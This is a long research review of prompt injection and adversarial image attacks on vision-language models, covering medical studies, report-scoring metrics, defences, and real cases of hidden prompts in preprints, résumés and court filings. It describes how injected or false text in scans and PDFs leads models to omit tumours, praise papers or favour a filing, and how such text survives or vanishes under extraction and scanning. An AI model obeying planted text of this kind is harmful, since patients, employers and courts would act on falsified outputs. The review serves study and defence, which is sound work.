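The tests so far all used general-purpose models, as far as the papers name them. Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, compared three of these with MedGemma, an open model that Google trained for medicine. Like the oncology study, theirs used 18 cancer cases, three for each of the same six kinds of image. They tested injected instructions, typed or placed in the image, and separately tested perturbations computed on public models.

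| Model | Success of injected instructions | Success of transferred perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 38% | 37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69% | 17% |

Shiroshima and Takemoto suggest that medical training makes a model more resistant to injected instructions. Their evidence is weak because they tested only one medical model, MedGemma, which differs from the others in more than its training. It may resist injected instructions because it is worse at following instructions in general, like the small open models in Zhu's tiger test.

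Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, got a less encouraging result with false evidence. They wrote a wrong diagnosis or biopsy result in low-contrast letters on each of 344 photographs of skin lesions. Two open models of similar size, the general Qwen2.5-VL and the medical LLaVA-Med, then classified each lesion as cancer or not. Averaged over the two models, balanced accuracy (the mean of the percentage of cancers and the percentage of non-cancers classified correctly) fell from 74% to 38%. Guessing would give 50%, so the writing influenced the answers more than the skin did. Blurring or compressing the photographs lowered balanced accuracy only from 74% to 66%.

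The researchers then gave both models software that retrieved similar photographs, and asked each question five times. LLaVA-Med gave the same wrong answer in at least four of the five runs for 48% of images, compared with 40% for Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA-Med was also worse at using the software, which may explain part of the gap. Medical training may make a model less likely to follow an instruction in an image but no less likely to rely on a false biopsy result. Nobody has tested both kinds of text on the same medical and general models.

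The perturbation results from Shiroshima and Takemoto are useful because they come from images of tumours, whereas most transfer experiments on commercial models used everyday photographs. The 44% success rate on GPT-5 is weak evidence that a computed pattern can change a medical answer on a model whose weights the attacker doesn't have. The 6% rate for Claude 4 Sonnet is what one success in 18 cases would give. The abstract also doesn't state how large the pixel changes were, or how often the models missed the tumours without the attack. With full access to MedGemma, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, which fits the earlier results on open models.

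*VSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2025), a larger project on medical models, is hard to use. Its attacks on chest X-rays were mostly typed text, noise and overlaid patterns, with little readable writing in the image. Two AI models scored the answers on eight scales, and the paper reports the correlation between their scores as above 0.82 on every scale in one place and between 0.22 and 0.76 in another. It also reports average disagreements of 3 to 6 points, although each scale runs only from 0 to 4.

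### Warnings, second opinions and text detectors

Several of these researchers also tried to stop their own attacks, usually by adding a sentence to the request. Clusmann and colleagues reminded the models in the oncology study to keep to the highest ethical standards. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answers that reported no tumour under attack fell from 35 of 54 (64.8%) to 15 of 54 (27.8%). That model missed 17% of tumours even without an attack, so the reminder seems to have removed most of the injected instruction's effect. It didn't help with Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core.

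A more specific warning did little against pen marks. The researchers told the models to look only at the tissue, because labels and watermarks could be misleading. Accuracy with misleading text rose from 2.8% to 6.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 4.2% to 4.7% on Claude 3 Opus, and it stayed at zero on GPT-4o. In the pen-mark paper, Clusmann and colleagues suggest that an instruction contradicting an obvious tumour may alert a model, whereas a label is normal on a slide. An appeal to ethics can also do little when the model has no reason to think the label is false.

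The defensive prompt in the brain MRI test did better, but three of the ten models still reported a tumour in every tumour-free scan when the image contained invisible text. In the bleeding test, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen 2.5-VL's score under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

Zhang and colleagues propose checking whether the steps agree with the verdict. With the overlay, Qwen 2.5-VL got the colour right in 87% of answers and the verdict right in 67%, so in at least 20% it must have identified the colour of blood but still answered that there was no bleeding. A check could flag these conflicts, but it would miss answers in which the false text had also changed the steps.

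Asking a second copy of the same model to check the answer has a similar problem, because that copy receives the same injected instruction. Clusmann and colleagues gave the second copy the image and the first answer, told it to search for malicious content, and let it either repeat the answer or write a better one. The check failed for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Reka Core.

Paul and colleagues examined this weakness in more detail, using two diagnoses produced in different ways. Software searched a collection of labelled skin photographs for the five most similar to the patient's, and their majority label was the first diagnosis. The language model gave the second, after receiving the search results. If the two diagnoses differed, the system could raise an alarm. But when the only possible answers are cancer and not cancer, two wrong diagnoses are always identical. The largest share of faulty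 cases that the alarm can catch is therefore

R = D / (D + J)

where D is the share of images on which exactly one diagnosis is wrong, and J is the share on which both are.

The order of two processing steps changed R greatly. When the software shrank the whole photograph before searching, the injected letters became too small to affect the search much. The language model was often wrong while the search was right, so D was about 46%, J was 35% and R was 57%. When the software first cropped the photograph to the lesion, the letters stayed large enough to affect the search as well. D fell to about 22%, J rose to 55% and R fell to 29%. Without an attack, the two designs were almost equally accurate, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

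These results are for text on the lesion itself. When the researchers put the text in the margin instead, both diagnoses were wrong in at most 9% of cases, because the software either cropped it out or shrank it too much. This is encouraging for the liver case, where the line is in the black margin, but only if the hospital's software crops the margin before the model receives the scan.

The extra software made the system's answers worse under attack. Balanced accuracy was 38% for the language models alone and 25% to 27% with the search results, because the false text led the software to retrieve photographs that seemed to confirm it. The models' average stated confidence in the cropped version was still 86%.

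Paul and colleagues then combined the alarm with simple image statistics. When either flagged a possible problem, the system queried the language model again without the search results and gave no answer if the model's answers kept changing. For whole-photograph search, this cut stable wrong answers from 38% to 16% of the answers given, and the system still answered 82% of cases. For cropped search, the share fell only from 44% to 40%.

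Software that only looked for text did much better, catching 83% of the altered photographs while flagging 5% of the clean ones. It worked because it didn't try to diagnose anything, so the false diagnosis couldn't mislead it. However, there is usually no reason for a skin photograph to contain writing. On CT scans with patient labels, the same detector would find text every time, and a person or another program would still have to decide which words belonged there.

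### Short answers and older models

The designs differ in the kind of text they used, but nearly all of them scored a short answer:

| Study | Images | Text in the image | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusmann and colleagues, oncology | 18 cancer cases | Injected instruction | Reporting the tumour |
| Clusmann and colleagues, pen marks | 72 slides | False evidence | The right stage, node count, mutation or organ |
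| Akbasli and colleagues | 600 brain MRI studies | False report, or invisible text of unclear kind | Tumour or no tumour |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 surgical clips | False evidence | The right yes-or-no answer or category |
| Shiroshima and Takemoto | 18 cancer cases | Injected instruction | Not stated in the abstract |
| Paul and colleagues | 344 skin photographs | False evidence | Cancer or not cancer |

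The oncology study's task was the closest to writing a report, because the models had to fill in a template. But the lesion score didn't measure whether the other sentences were right. An answer that left out the tumour but described everything else correctly got the same score as one that was wrong throughout, although the first would be much harder for a doctor to catch.

Most of the samples were small. If an attack works on 12 of 18 cases, or 67%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 87%. Running each case three times shows how much a model's answers vary but doesn't show how the model would do on other patients. The oncology study used conspicuous tumours, and the surgical study used clips with clear answers, so attacks could succeed more often on small or doubtful lesions.

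None of these experiments tested a product in routine use. Akbasli and colleagues note that no one had validated any of their ten models for clinical diagnosis, and Zhang and colleagues describe theirs as research tools without approval for clinical use. A hospital system would have its own instructions, preprocessing and checks, and would usually handle a full examination instead of one chosen image. These differences could weaken an attack, but the cropping experiment shows that an extra processing step can also make an attack harder to detect.

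The tested models are also getting old. Clusmann and colleagues ran the oncology tests in the summer of 2024. The newest models came out in 2025, not counting the ten in the brain MRI test, which the abstract doesn't name. The 2025 models weren't clearly more resistant than the 2024 ones. Injected instructions succeeded 67% of the time on GPT-4o and 57% on GPT-5, but 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 48% on Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures come from two studies whose attacks may have differed, so they can't establish a trend.

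The closest evidence for models released in 2026 is the document test by Chen and colleagues, in which plain instructions in the image seldom worked on GPT-5.5 and never worked on Claude Opus 4.7. An instruction to call a liver healthy might fail more often today than in 2024, but the test didn't cover false evidence.

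## How does a manipulated image alter a whole written report?

Most of the medical experiments scored one finding per image, but a radiology report contains many. It usually describes the organs in a findings section and ends with a short impression, or conclusion, which highlights the most important findings and often recommends next steps. The impression is based on the findings section, so a nodule missing from the findings will usually be missing from the impression too.

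Some doctors read little of a radiology report beyond its conclusion. A French survey of 1,250 physicians, *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, found that 60.3% frequently read the whole report, 17.4% frequently read only the conclusion, and 55.7% copy the conclusion into their own records. The respondents were mostly young doctors who answered through mailing lists or social media, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. *Decoding collaboration obstacles*, a smaller survey of specialists who work with neuroradiologists, found that 23 of 59 mainly read the impression, but 57 said they always or usually look at the images as well.

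### The ways a report can be wrong

A report can leave out a finding (omission), include one that isn't there (fabrication), or get the details of a real one wrong, such as its size or position. It can also compare the scan with an earlier one that the model never received.

Models make such errors without any attack. In *HalluCXR* (2026), five of six leading models reported disease on normal chest X-rays, with near-perfect stated confidence. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), physicians checked reports on 22 X-ray examinations from outside the training collection. They found unsupported comparisons with earlier images in 20 cases for an existing system and 9 for the new system.

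A false sentence that an attacker plants in a report can pass for an ordinary model error. Someone who notices it will probably blame the model and has no particular reason to examine the image file. *HalluCXR* found that longer answers were more likely to contain hallucinations, and it proposes using length as a warning sign. That wouldn't help against an attack that makes the model omit something, because omissions tend to make the report shorter.

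### From one false statement to the next

The model normally writes the findings before the impression, so by the time it reaches the impression, its own findings are part of its input. Suppose a model mentions a nodule in the impression 95% of the time if its findings mention one, and 3% of the time if they don't. Without an attack, the findings mention the nodule in 90% of reports. The share of impressions that mention it is then

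0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.03 = 86%

If an attack lowers the 90% to 30%, the share becomes

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.03 = 31%

The attacker only had to suppress the nodule in the findings. These numbers are invented, and a real altered image would also affect the impression directly.

Some evidence suggests that models rely too heavily on their own earlier text. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) used image descriptions that contradicted the picture and implied a wrong answer to a question about it. In the paper's examples, models relied on the description rather than the picture.

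*DRRG* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a chest X-ray. A generator reported patchy areas of infiltrate (abnormal material in the lung), although the radiologist had seen no definite infiltrate. It added that the lungs looked worse than the day before and that infection couldn't be excluded. Zhou and colleagues attribute the later errors to the first one, which may be only partly right. The radiologist had no earlier films for comparison, and the generator had already called a catheter "new" in its first sentence, so the invented comparison may have begun there. The generator also misjudged the size of the heart, which seems to be a separate mistake.

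*Seeing Far and Clearly* (2025) uses a language model to check an image description sentence by sentence, find the first false statement, and sort later false statements into those that follow from it and those that don't. Applying this method to reports generated from manipulated images would show how far a planted error spreads.

Zhou and colleagues built a generator that fills in words across the whole report and can revise uncertain ones before it finishes. In one example, it first described several absent findings as present, then corrected these errors in later steps. Revision is less likely to fix an error caused by an altered image than a slip in the writing, because every revision uses the same image.

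The position of the altered image in a sequence might also matter. *Mitigating Behavioral Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models for Sequential Images* (2025) found that disturbing the first 10% of a video's frames increased hallucinations more than disturbing other parts. A CT examination is also a sequence of images, so altering an early slice might do the most harm. But in the surgical video test, only one of the four models did much worse with a false overlay in the first frame than with one in the last.

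A planted error can be confined to one part of a report. *SliceWorld* (2026) describes a CT report generator with an adjustable internal value for lesions. In one example, setting this value to zero removed a sentence about an abnormal area next to the lung's lining and left the surrounding anatomy in place. In another, inserting a lesion value from a different case added an adrenal mass and left the unrelated findings unchanged. These are selected examples, and the researchers changed the model's internal state instead of the scan. An attacker would still want a similarly limited change, because further errors would give a reader more chances to notice that something is wrong. The report's impression would also have to agree with the false findings.

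Some systems choose a report's content before they write the sentences. *RA-RRG* (2025) retrieves key phrases to match the X-ray, and a language model turns them into a report. The language model removed a few wrong findings, but most retrieval errors reached the final text. An attacker could therefore target the retrieval step, and *Medusa* (2025) describes such attacks on medical systems.

### Removing and adding findings in chest CT reports

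*No Evidence of Disease* (Irshad, Kim and Kim, 2026), presented at a medical imaging conference that July, is the most direct test of such an attack. It tested attacks on two models that write chest CT reports, using scans from RadGenome, a public dataset. An earlier paper, *CoRPA* (2025), attacked chest X-rays in ways modelled on missed and misread clinical features, but it tested those attacks on classifiers rather than models that write reports.

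Irshad and colleagues' threat model, Clinically Risky Adversarial Report Generation, defines which changes to a report count as clinically realistic and dangerous. The attacker either removes a high-risk finding, such as a nodule, from the report, which could lead to a missed diagnosis, or adds one that the scan doesn't show, which could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. They report that their attack achieved both. To their knowledge, this was the first experiment to show that leading CT report generators can be deceived in this way.

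The attack alters both the CT volume and the text prompt that accompanies it, so it is not purely an image attack. Someone who supplies scans but can't change the prompt couldn't carry it out in this form. The result shows that the attack is possible, but the abstract gives no success rates and doesn't separate the effects of the two changes, so it is unclear whether altering the scan alone would be enough.

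A useful success rate for an omission attack would count only scans on which the model reported the finding before the attack:

omission rate = findings reported before the attack but not after it ÷ findings reported before it

This leaves out nodules that the model would have missed anyway. Researchers would also need to count how many other statements changed.

### A hundred-word report with the nodule removed

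Suppose a chest X-ray showed a possible nodule in the right upper lobe, and the patient's doctor ordered a CT scan to check. This invented report is correct and has exactly 100 words, counting the two headings:

> Findings: The lungs are well expanded. There is a spiculated 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe. There is no consolidation, pleural effusion or pneumothorax. The trachea and main bronchi are clear. The heart is normal in size, with no pericardial effusion. The thoracic aorta is normal in calibre. There are no enlarged lymph nodes in the chest. The visible parts of the liver, spleen and adrenal glands are normal. There are mild degenerative changes in the thoracic spine, with no sign of destructive bone disease.
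>
> Impression: The nodule in the right upper lobe is suspicious. The patient needs further tests.

"Spiculated" means that the nodule has spiky edges, which can be a sign of cancer. After a successful attack, three sentences are different:

| Correct report | Altered report |
|---|---|
| There is a spiculated 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe. | There is no nodule in the right upper lobe. |
| Suspicious nodule in the right upper lobe. | No nodule in the right upper lobe. |
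| The patient needs further tests. | The patient needs no further tests. |

The altered report omits five words from the correct report ("a", "spiculated", "9", "mm" and "suspicious") and adds "no" three times. The other 95 of its 98 words match the correct report in the same order.

ROUGE-L, a common score for generated text, uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. Ignoring punctuation and capitals, it comes to

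2 × 95 ÷ (100 + 98) = 0.96

BLEU-4, a common score, counts the runs of one to four words that the altered report shares with the correct one. Of the altered report's 98 words, 95 match. For runs of two, three and four words, the counts are 91 of 97, 87 of 96 and 84 of 95. The geometric mean of these four shares, with a small deduction because the altered report is shorter, gives a score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

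For comparison, the generator built by Zhou and colleagues scored 0.343 on ROUGE-L and 0.210 on BLEU-4 on a large set of real chest X-ray reports, the best results among the systems they compared. These scores are low partly because two correct reports can use different words. A radiologist's report that described the nodule correctly in her own words could easily score below the altered report, even though following the altered report would mean sending home a patient with possible cancer.

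### Scores that register the missing nodule

Other measures are meant to compare the medical content. CheXpert-F1 uses software to label 14 kinds of observation in each chest X-ray report, such as fluid around the lungs, and then compares the labels. A version for CT with a label for nodules would detect the change in the example.

A label that records only whether a report mentions a nodule can miss dangerous changes. If the altered report described a smooth 3 mm nodule, called it benign and recommended no further tests, both it and the original would still be labelled as having a nodule. *CT-FineBench* (2026) tests for this weakness by having a language model rewrite CT reports with errors in details such as size, shape and severity, while keeping most of the wording. The model is told not to add or remove findings, so the test covers false details but not omissions.

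RadGraph-F1 compares the medical terms in two reports and the relations between them. GREEN uses a language model to look for clinically meaningful errors. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) also counts false and missing findings, but it takes the patient's age and the reason for the scan into account and stops normal findings from dominating the score. Limiting the influence of normal findings would help here, because most of the example consists of normal findings that the attack did not change.

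The last two columns of this table are inferences from how the measures work:

| Measure | What it compares | Nodule removed | Nodule made to look benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L | Words | Falls slightly | Falls slightly |
| CheXpert-F1, adapted for CT | Presence of listed conditions | Registers a wrong label | Probably misses it |
| RadGraph-F1 | Medical terms and relations | Registers it, diluted by unchanged terms | Registers some of it |
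| GREEN | Clinically meaningful errors | Should register it | Should register it |
| CRIMSON, adapted for CT | Errors, with clinical context | Should register it strongly | Should register it |

Averaging can hide the attack even if the measure catches it. Zhou and colleagues used 3,858 test reports, and ten altered ones would be about 0.3% of them. *SPEC-CXR* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) evaluates each type of finding separately, which would at least keep errors about nodules from disappearing among correct statements about the heart. A handful of attacks would still be hard to see in an average over thousands of patients. Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) argue in *CTest-Metric* that the field still relies on poor measures, and they propose a common framework for testing them.

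All the measures in the table also need a correct report for comparison. Researchers have one for each test scan, but a hospital that uses a model to write the first report on a scan does not. The hospital can use these scores to choose a model, but not to detect that a particular report is missing a nodule.

### Where the false report goes next

Once the report is in the patient's record, other people and programs use it without going back to the scan. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on what happens to an omission, in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*. They took the impressions of 300 CT and MRI reports and deleted up to three of the points with the most medical terms. Six language models then wrote patient summaries from the original and shortened versions.

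GPT-5-mini's summaries fully reflected the deletion in 87% to 90% of cases, depending on the prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's did so in 89% to 90%. This counts as good performance because a summariser shouldn't mention findings that aren't in its source, but it also means that a better summariser passes on an omission more reliably. A language model scored the summaries, and its agreement with two radiologists was only moderate, though about as good as their agreement with each other.

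False details carried over into summaries less often than deletions did. When Paschali and colleagues swapped medical terms in reports, GPT-5-mini's summaries fully reflected the changes in only 39% to 40% of cases and partly reflected them in another 42% to 43%. Some of these reports had up to 16 substitutions, which made it harder to reflect them all. Even so, an attacker who deletes a nodule from the report probably has a better chance of deceiving the patient than one who changes its description.

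An omission is especially hard to catch if nobody was looking for the nodule. *Natural language processing of radiology reports for the detection of thromboembolic diseases* cites an emergency department study of 589 chest scans for blood clots in the lungs, in which 9% showed a clot and 24% showed something else that needed follow-up. According to *The FIND Program*, the doctor who ordered the scan is normally responsible for passing on such findings, but in an emergency that doctor is often not the patient's regular one. In *Primary Care Physicians’ Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries*, family doctors said they worried that nobody would tell them about nodules found in hospital. If the radiology report doesn't mention the nodule, a discharge summary based on that report won't either.

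Software meant to catch forgotten findings can fail for the same reason. The blood-clot paper describes a program that searches radiology reports for findings that need follow-up, and that program would find nothing in the altered report. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) used a language model to convert archived reports into standard templates. Doctors found added content in only 1.0% of the converted X-ray reports and 1.5% of the converted CT reports. Such a system would probably copy "no nodule" into the archive accurately, so a researcher who later counted the nodules there would miss one.

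No study has followed a report altered through its image along this whole path. The evidence for each step varies:

| Step | Likely effect of the missing nodule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor copies the conclusion | The record says there is no nodule | Survey documents the copying; effect inferred |
| Patient summary | The summary leaves it out | Measured with deleted text |
| Discharge summary | The family doctor never learns of it | Interviews document the reliance; effect inferred |
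| Follow-up software | The patient isn't on the list | Software documented; effect inferred |
| Structured archive or registry | The entry shows no nodule | Conversion to templates documented; effect inferred |
| Worklist priority | The case may wait longer | Inferred |
| Referral letter | Nobody writes one, or it repeats the error | Inferred |
| Billing record | The diagnosis code may omit the nodule | Inferred |

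Checking the original scan again could keep a false report from affecting later decisions. *Automated triage to a virtual lung nodule clinic* describes a service that uses software to measure nodules on CT. When experts reviewed 243 scans, they found that the original reports had missed nodules on four and gave a wrong follow-up plan, or none, for another 20, though nobody had attacked these reports. A false report wouldn't mislead software that works from the scan, but an altered scan might.

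### The same error on a scanned form

Companies also use VLMs to extract data from scanned documents. Suppose a model extracts 20 fields from a supplier's £1,200 invoice, including the supplier's bank account number. If text in the scan makes the model return an attacker's account number instead, and the other 19 fields are right, the extraction is 95% accurate but the company pays the £1,200 to the attacker.

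Some false statements are easier to catch on an invoice than in a radiology report. If the attacker changed the total to £2,200, software could add up the items and find the error. It can also flag a missing required field. A radiology report that omits a nodule has no blank field or incorrect sum to reveal the omission. A changed account number on an invoice can't be caught this way either, because it doesn't depend on any other field. Checking it requires something outside the document, such as the supplier's details on file.

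In the closest documented test, Chen and colleagues used text on scanned documents to make models call software tools. They did not measure how often injected text changed an extracted field, so the invoice case is an inference. Changing one account number might be easier than producing a complete tool call, especially if the attacker uses false evidence instead of an instruction. A line stating that the supplier has changed banks would be enough, and honest suppliers sometimes put the same line on their invoices.

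## Has anyone done this outside experiments?

Some authors, job applicants and litigants have hidden text in documents from human readers, hoping that software would read it and judge them more favourably. A supplier who added a false line about new bank details to an invoice would be doing much the same thing. In the cases that follow, the text was stored in the file as characters, which software can extract without producing an image of the page. When such text misleads a model, it is prompt injection but not image prompt injection.

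### Manuscripts addressed to AI reviewers

The first cases to get wide attention were in preprints, papers that researchers post online, often before peer review. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported hidden prompts in papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, by the security specialist Schneier, quotes a passage that puts the number at 17 papers, most of them in computer science. The authors used white or tiny text to tell any AI reader to praise the paper or recommend accepting it. These prompts could mislead only reviewers and editors who relied on a model's opinion of the paper.

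Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the preprint site arXiv for typical phrases and found 18 papers with hidden prompts. Ten contained a plain request for a positive review, three a request to recommend acceptance, and two both. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, with strengths to praise and some small, easily fixed weaknesses to mention. These three are the closest to a manipulated radiology report, because a review with a few mild criticisms looks much like an honest one.

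According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some researchers are hiding secret messages in their papers*, the journal *Nature* also counted 18 preprints, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. The two lists may well overlap. Lin treats 18 as a minimum because authors could hide text in the version they submit for review and remove it before posting the paper. A search for known phrases also misses hidden text that is worded differently.

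Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective* reports that one researcher withdrew his paper and another defended the hidden text as protection against "lazy reviewers". Lin rejects this defence because a trap for reviewers who use AI doesn't need to ask for praise. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a tool for finding hidden prompts, describes a real trap in a preprint whose hidden text asked for an irrelevant story. The story would have exposed a careless reviewer without helping the authors.

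### Would the instructions have worked?

Lin doesn't identify any real review that the hidden text changed. In Lin's own test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. Lin also cites experiments in which injection was much more successful, including one where it raised the average review score from 5.34 to 7.99.

Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin published a larger experiment in the journal *Scientometrics* in July 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication on web search, they put hidden instructions into 100 real papers and collected 42,000 outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini. Some were meant to make the review more positive or negative. Others were meant to help journals and conferences catch reviewers who used AI without permission. One of these told the model to refuse the task,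 another told it to replace some Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, and a third directed the reviewer to a web address that would alert the organisers when visited.

Making the review positive, forcing a refusal and redirecting the reviewer each worked more than 98% of the time on both ChatGPT and Gemini. The Cyrillic letters appeared in 94% of ChatGPT's outputs and 88% of Gemini's. Search Engine Journal gives no figure for making a review negative.

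These rates are far higher than those for plain instructions in Chen and colleagues' document tests, probably partly because a model that writes a glowing review is still doing what the user asked, unlike one that makes an unrequested tool call. The two sets of tests also used different models.

The same weakness can therefore help a dishonest author or catch a dishonest reviewer, but the traps will miss some reviewers. If a trap works 88% of the time, about one in eight AI-written reviews would carry no Cyrillic letters. A reviewer could avoid a trap in white text by giving the model screenshots of the paper instead of the file.

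### Two hundred thousand résumés

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, looked for hidden text in two collections totalling 196,682 résumés, which the recruitment-software company hireEZ had gathered since 2019. They used a program to find text that was tiny or left almost no visible mark on the page, then a language model to judge whether the applicant had hidden it deliberately. They flagged 2,030 résumés, 1.19% of one collection and 0.91% of the other.

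More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained only hidden professional content, such as lists of skills or requirements copied from a job advertisement. Based on the percentages for each collection, only about 140 résumés, or roughly 1 in 1,400, contained an instruction to a model. The other flagged résumés resemble false evidence if the applicants lacked the listed skills, but the study couldn't check whether they had them.

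Much of the hidden content probably wasn't aimed at language models. In the collection that goes back to 2019, the rate of hidden content was 0.6% to 0.8% before screening with language models became common. Applicants then had good reason to hide keywords from people while leaving them visible to keyword-matching software. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The paper's abstract mentions only the increase.

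The researchers call their 1% a lower bound, but the true figure could be lower or higher. Their manual review suggests that about 14% of the flags were mistakes, which would lower the figure to about 0.9%. They also read 100 résumés that had passed both the original check and a second one, and found no hidden text. A sample that small can't rule out that the checks missed hidden text in as many as 3% of résumés, several times the share they flagged.

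Nobody knows whether the hidden text got anyone an interview, because Zhang, Jiang and colleagues had no data on hiring decisions. hireEZ has since added both detection methods to its products. Employers sometimes find the text themselves. Search Engine Journal reports that in July 2026 a Stanford researcher hiring a laboratory technician found instructions in white 2.25-point type in several applications. Some of these told the model not to reveal that they existed.

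### A motion in white type

On 24 July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, filed a motion in a Connecticut court. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, he had scattered instructions through the motion in white 3-point type, telling any AI model that processed it to agree with it. In its decision, quoted in Berman (2026), *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, the court said the text might have misled software used by the court, its staff or the opposing lawyers.

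Judge Walter Spader Jr. noticed unusual white space while reading the filings on paper, as Bush and Gray (2026) describe in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*. The court ordered Elliott to explain himself, and he hid more text in response, including a joke on the morning of the hearing. On 6 August the judge barred him from filing electronically but let the lawsuit continue. Bush and Gray believe this is the first US decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court.

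Elliott said that he had been auditing the court to learn whether it used AI to review filings. The judge didn't believe him and punished the attempt. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect on any ruling. When 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, it produced a ruling against Elliott. When asked afterwards about prompt injection, it answered that it had noticed the text and ignored it. This was a single test, and a model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence.

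A Brazilian labour court had punished the same trick in May. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* reports that the court fined two lawyers about R$84,250, a tenth of the value of the claim. They had put white text in their petition instructing AI systems to contest it only superficially, so the most likely victim was an opposing lawyer who used a model to draft the defence. The defendant never responded to the claim, so the text had no effect on the defence. Sagin writes that the court found the text while analysing the file. Marques's *Prompt injection* credits the discovery to Galileu, an AI tool that Brazil's labour courts use and that the text could also have misled.

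In June the Rondônia state bar association suspended another lawyer while it investigated alleged hidden commands in a petition, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026).

### When hidden text becomes pixels

A PDF usually stores text as characters, along with their position, size and colour. Software that extracts the text copies the characters and generally ignores their appearance. Sagin says that most AI systems treat PDFs this way, and suggests checking for white text by selecting everything on a page and pasting it into a text editor, where the white words will appear in black. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026), an experiment with a white-text instruction in an invented CV, relied on the same extraction step.

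If the software instead turns the page into an image, it keeps only the colour of each pixel. A white letter and the white page around it both have the value 255 in red, green and blue, so the image contains no trace of the letter for a VLM to recover. Printing and scanning the page has the same result, because the printer puts no ink where the letter should be.

Small type can survive scanning if it is dark enough. Three-point type is 3/72 of an inch high, or 12.5 pixels in a scan at 300 pixels per inch, and a model might read it at that size. If software then shrinks the page from 2,550 pixels wide to 850, the type is only about 4 pixels high and almost certainly illegible.

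The table assumes that the system uses only one of the two methods:

| How the author hides the words | Software extracts the text | Software makes an image of the page |
|---|---|---|
| White on white | The model receives them | They disappear |
| Outside the page or underneath a picture | The model receives them | They disappear |
| Very small dark type | The model receives them | Legible only if the image is large enough |
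| Pale grey on white | The model receives them | They may survive |
| Faint words drawn inside a picture | It misses them | They may survive |

Some systems give the model both the extracted text and an image of the page, so white text still reaches the model even though the image doesn't show it.

The Connecticut judge's sanction requires Elliott to file on paper, so a model would read his filings as scanned images. His white text would vanish, because a printed page has no stored characters. Elliott told 404 Media that light grey text could still appear on a paper filing that the court later scanned. He is right, and the scanned text would then be an image prompt injection, like the faint line in the liver scan. Its effect would depend on the model, since low contrast stopped such instructions on two of the three commercial models that Chen and colleagues tested.

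### Medical scans, insurance photographs and inspections

None of these cases involves a medical scan, an insurance photograph or an inspection image. The Trail of Bits attacks worked on commercial products, but researchers carried them out as demonstrations. Brazilian judicial bodies have also started to warn about images. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a note for judges in Minas Gerais, lists image captions among the places where someone could put an instruction. A note from the regional labour court TRT-7 lists the images themselves.

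In radiology, *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* (Behrends) reports on a session at a 2026 European congress where speakers presented what it calls real-world cases. The attack it describes on a real health service is the 2021 ransomware attack that shut down Ireland's hospital computers. Its example of prompt injection in a scan is the experiment by Clusmann and colleagues. One speaker also warned about the headers of DICOM files, the format hospitals use to store scans. A header holds text such as the patient's name, so an instruction there would work like white text in a PDF and leave the picture unchanged.

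Such attacks may be rare in hospitals because few people would gain from them. A job applicant who deceives a screening program may get an interview, but a patient gains nothing from a missed tumour. The motives are more obvious in insurance and inspection. A claimant would profit if a model described a dented car as a wreck, as would a builder if it overlooked a crack. If only motive mattered, cases would probably appear there first, once companies let models assess these photographs with little human checking.

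The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that none exist unless someone has looked for them. Lin could find manuscripts with a search engine because the papers were public and their hidden words were stored as characters. The résumé researchers likewise looked for stored characters that a person couldn't see. Neither method would find faint words or a perturbation in the pixels of a scan. Medical scans and insurance photographs are also mostly private, so an outsider can't search them the way Lin searched arXiv.

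A proper search would have to be large. If 1 in 1,400 scans contained an instruction, the same rate as in the résumés, investigators would need to examine about 4,200 scans to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, even with a detector that never misses.

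## Would partial review catch a manipulated report?

A radiologist who looks at the original liver scan and sees the tumour will know the report is wrong, even if she never finds the hidden text. But hospitals adopt report-writing software partly to save radiologists' time, so they have a reason to check fewer reports, or to check each one less closely.

### How reports go out without a full check

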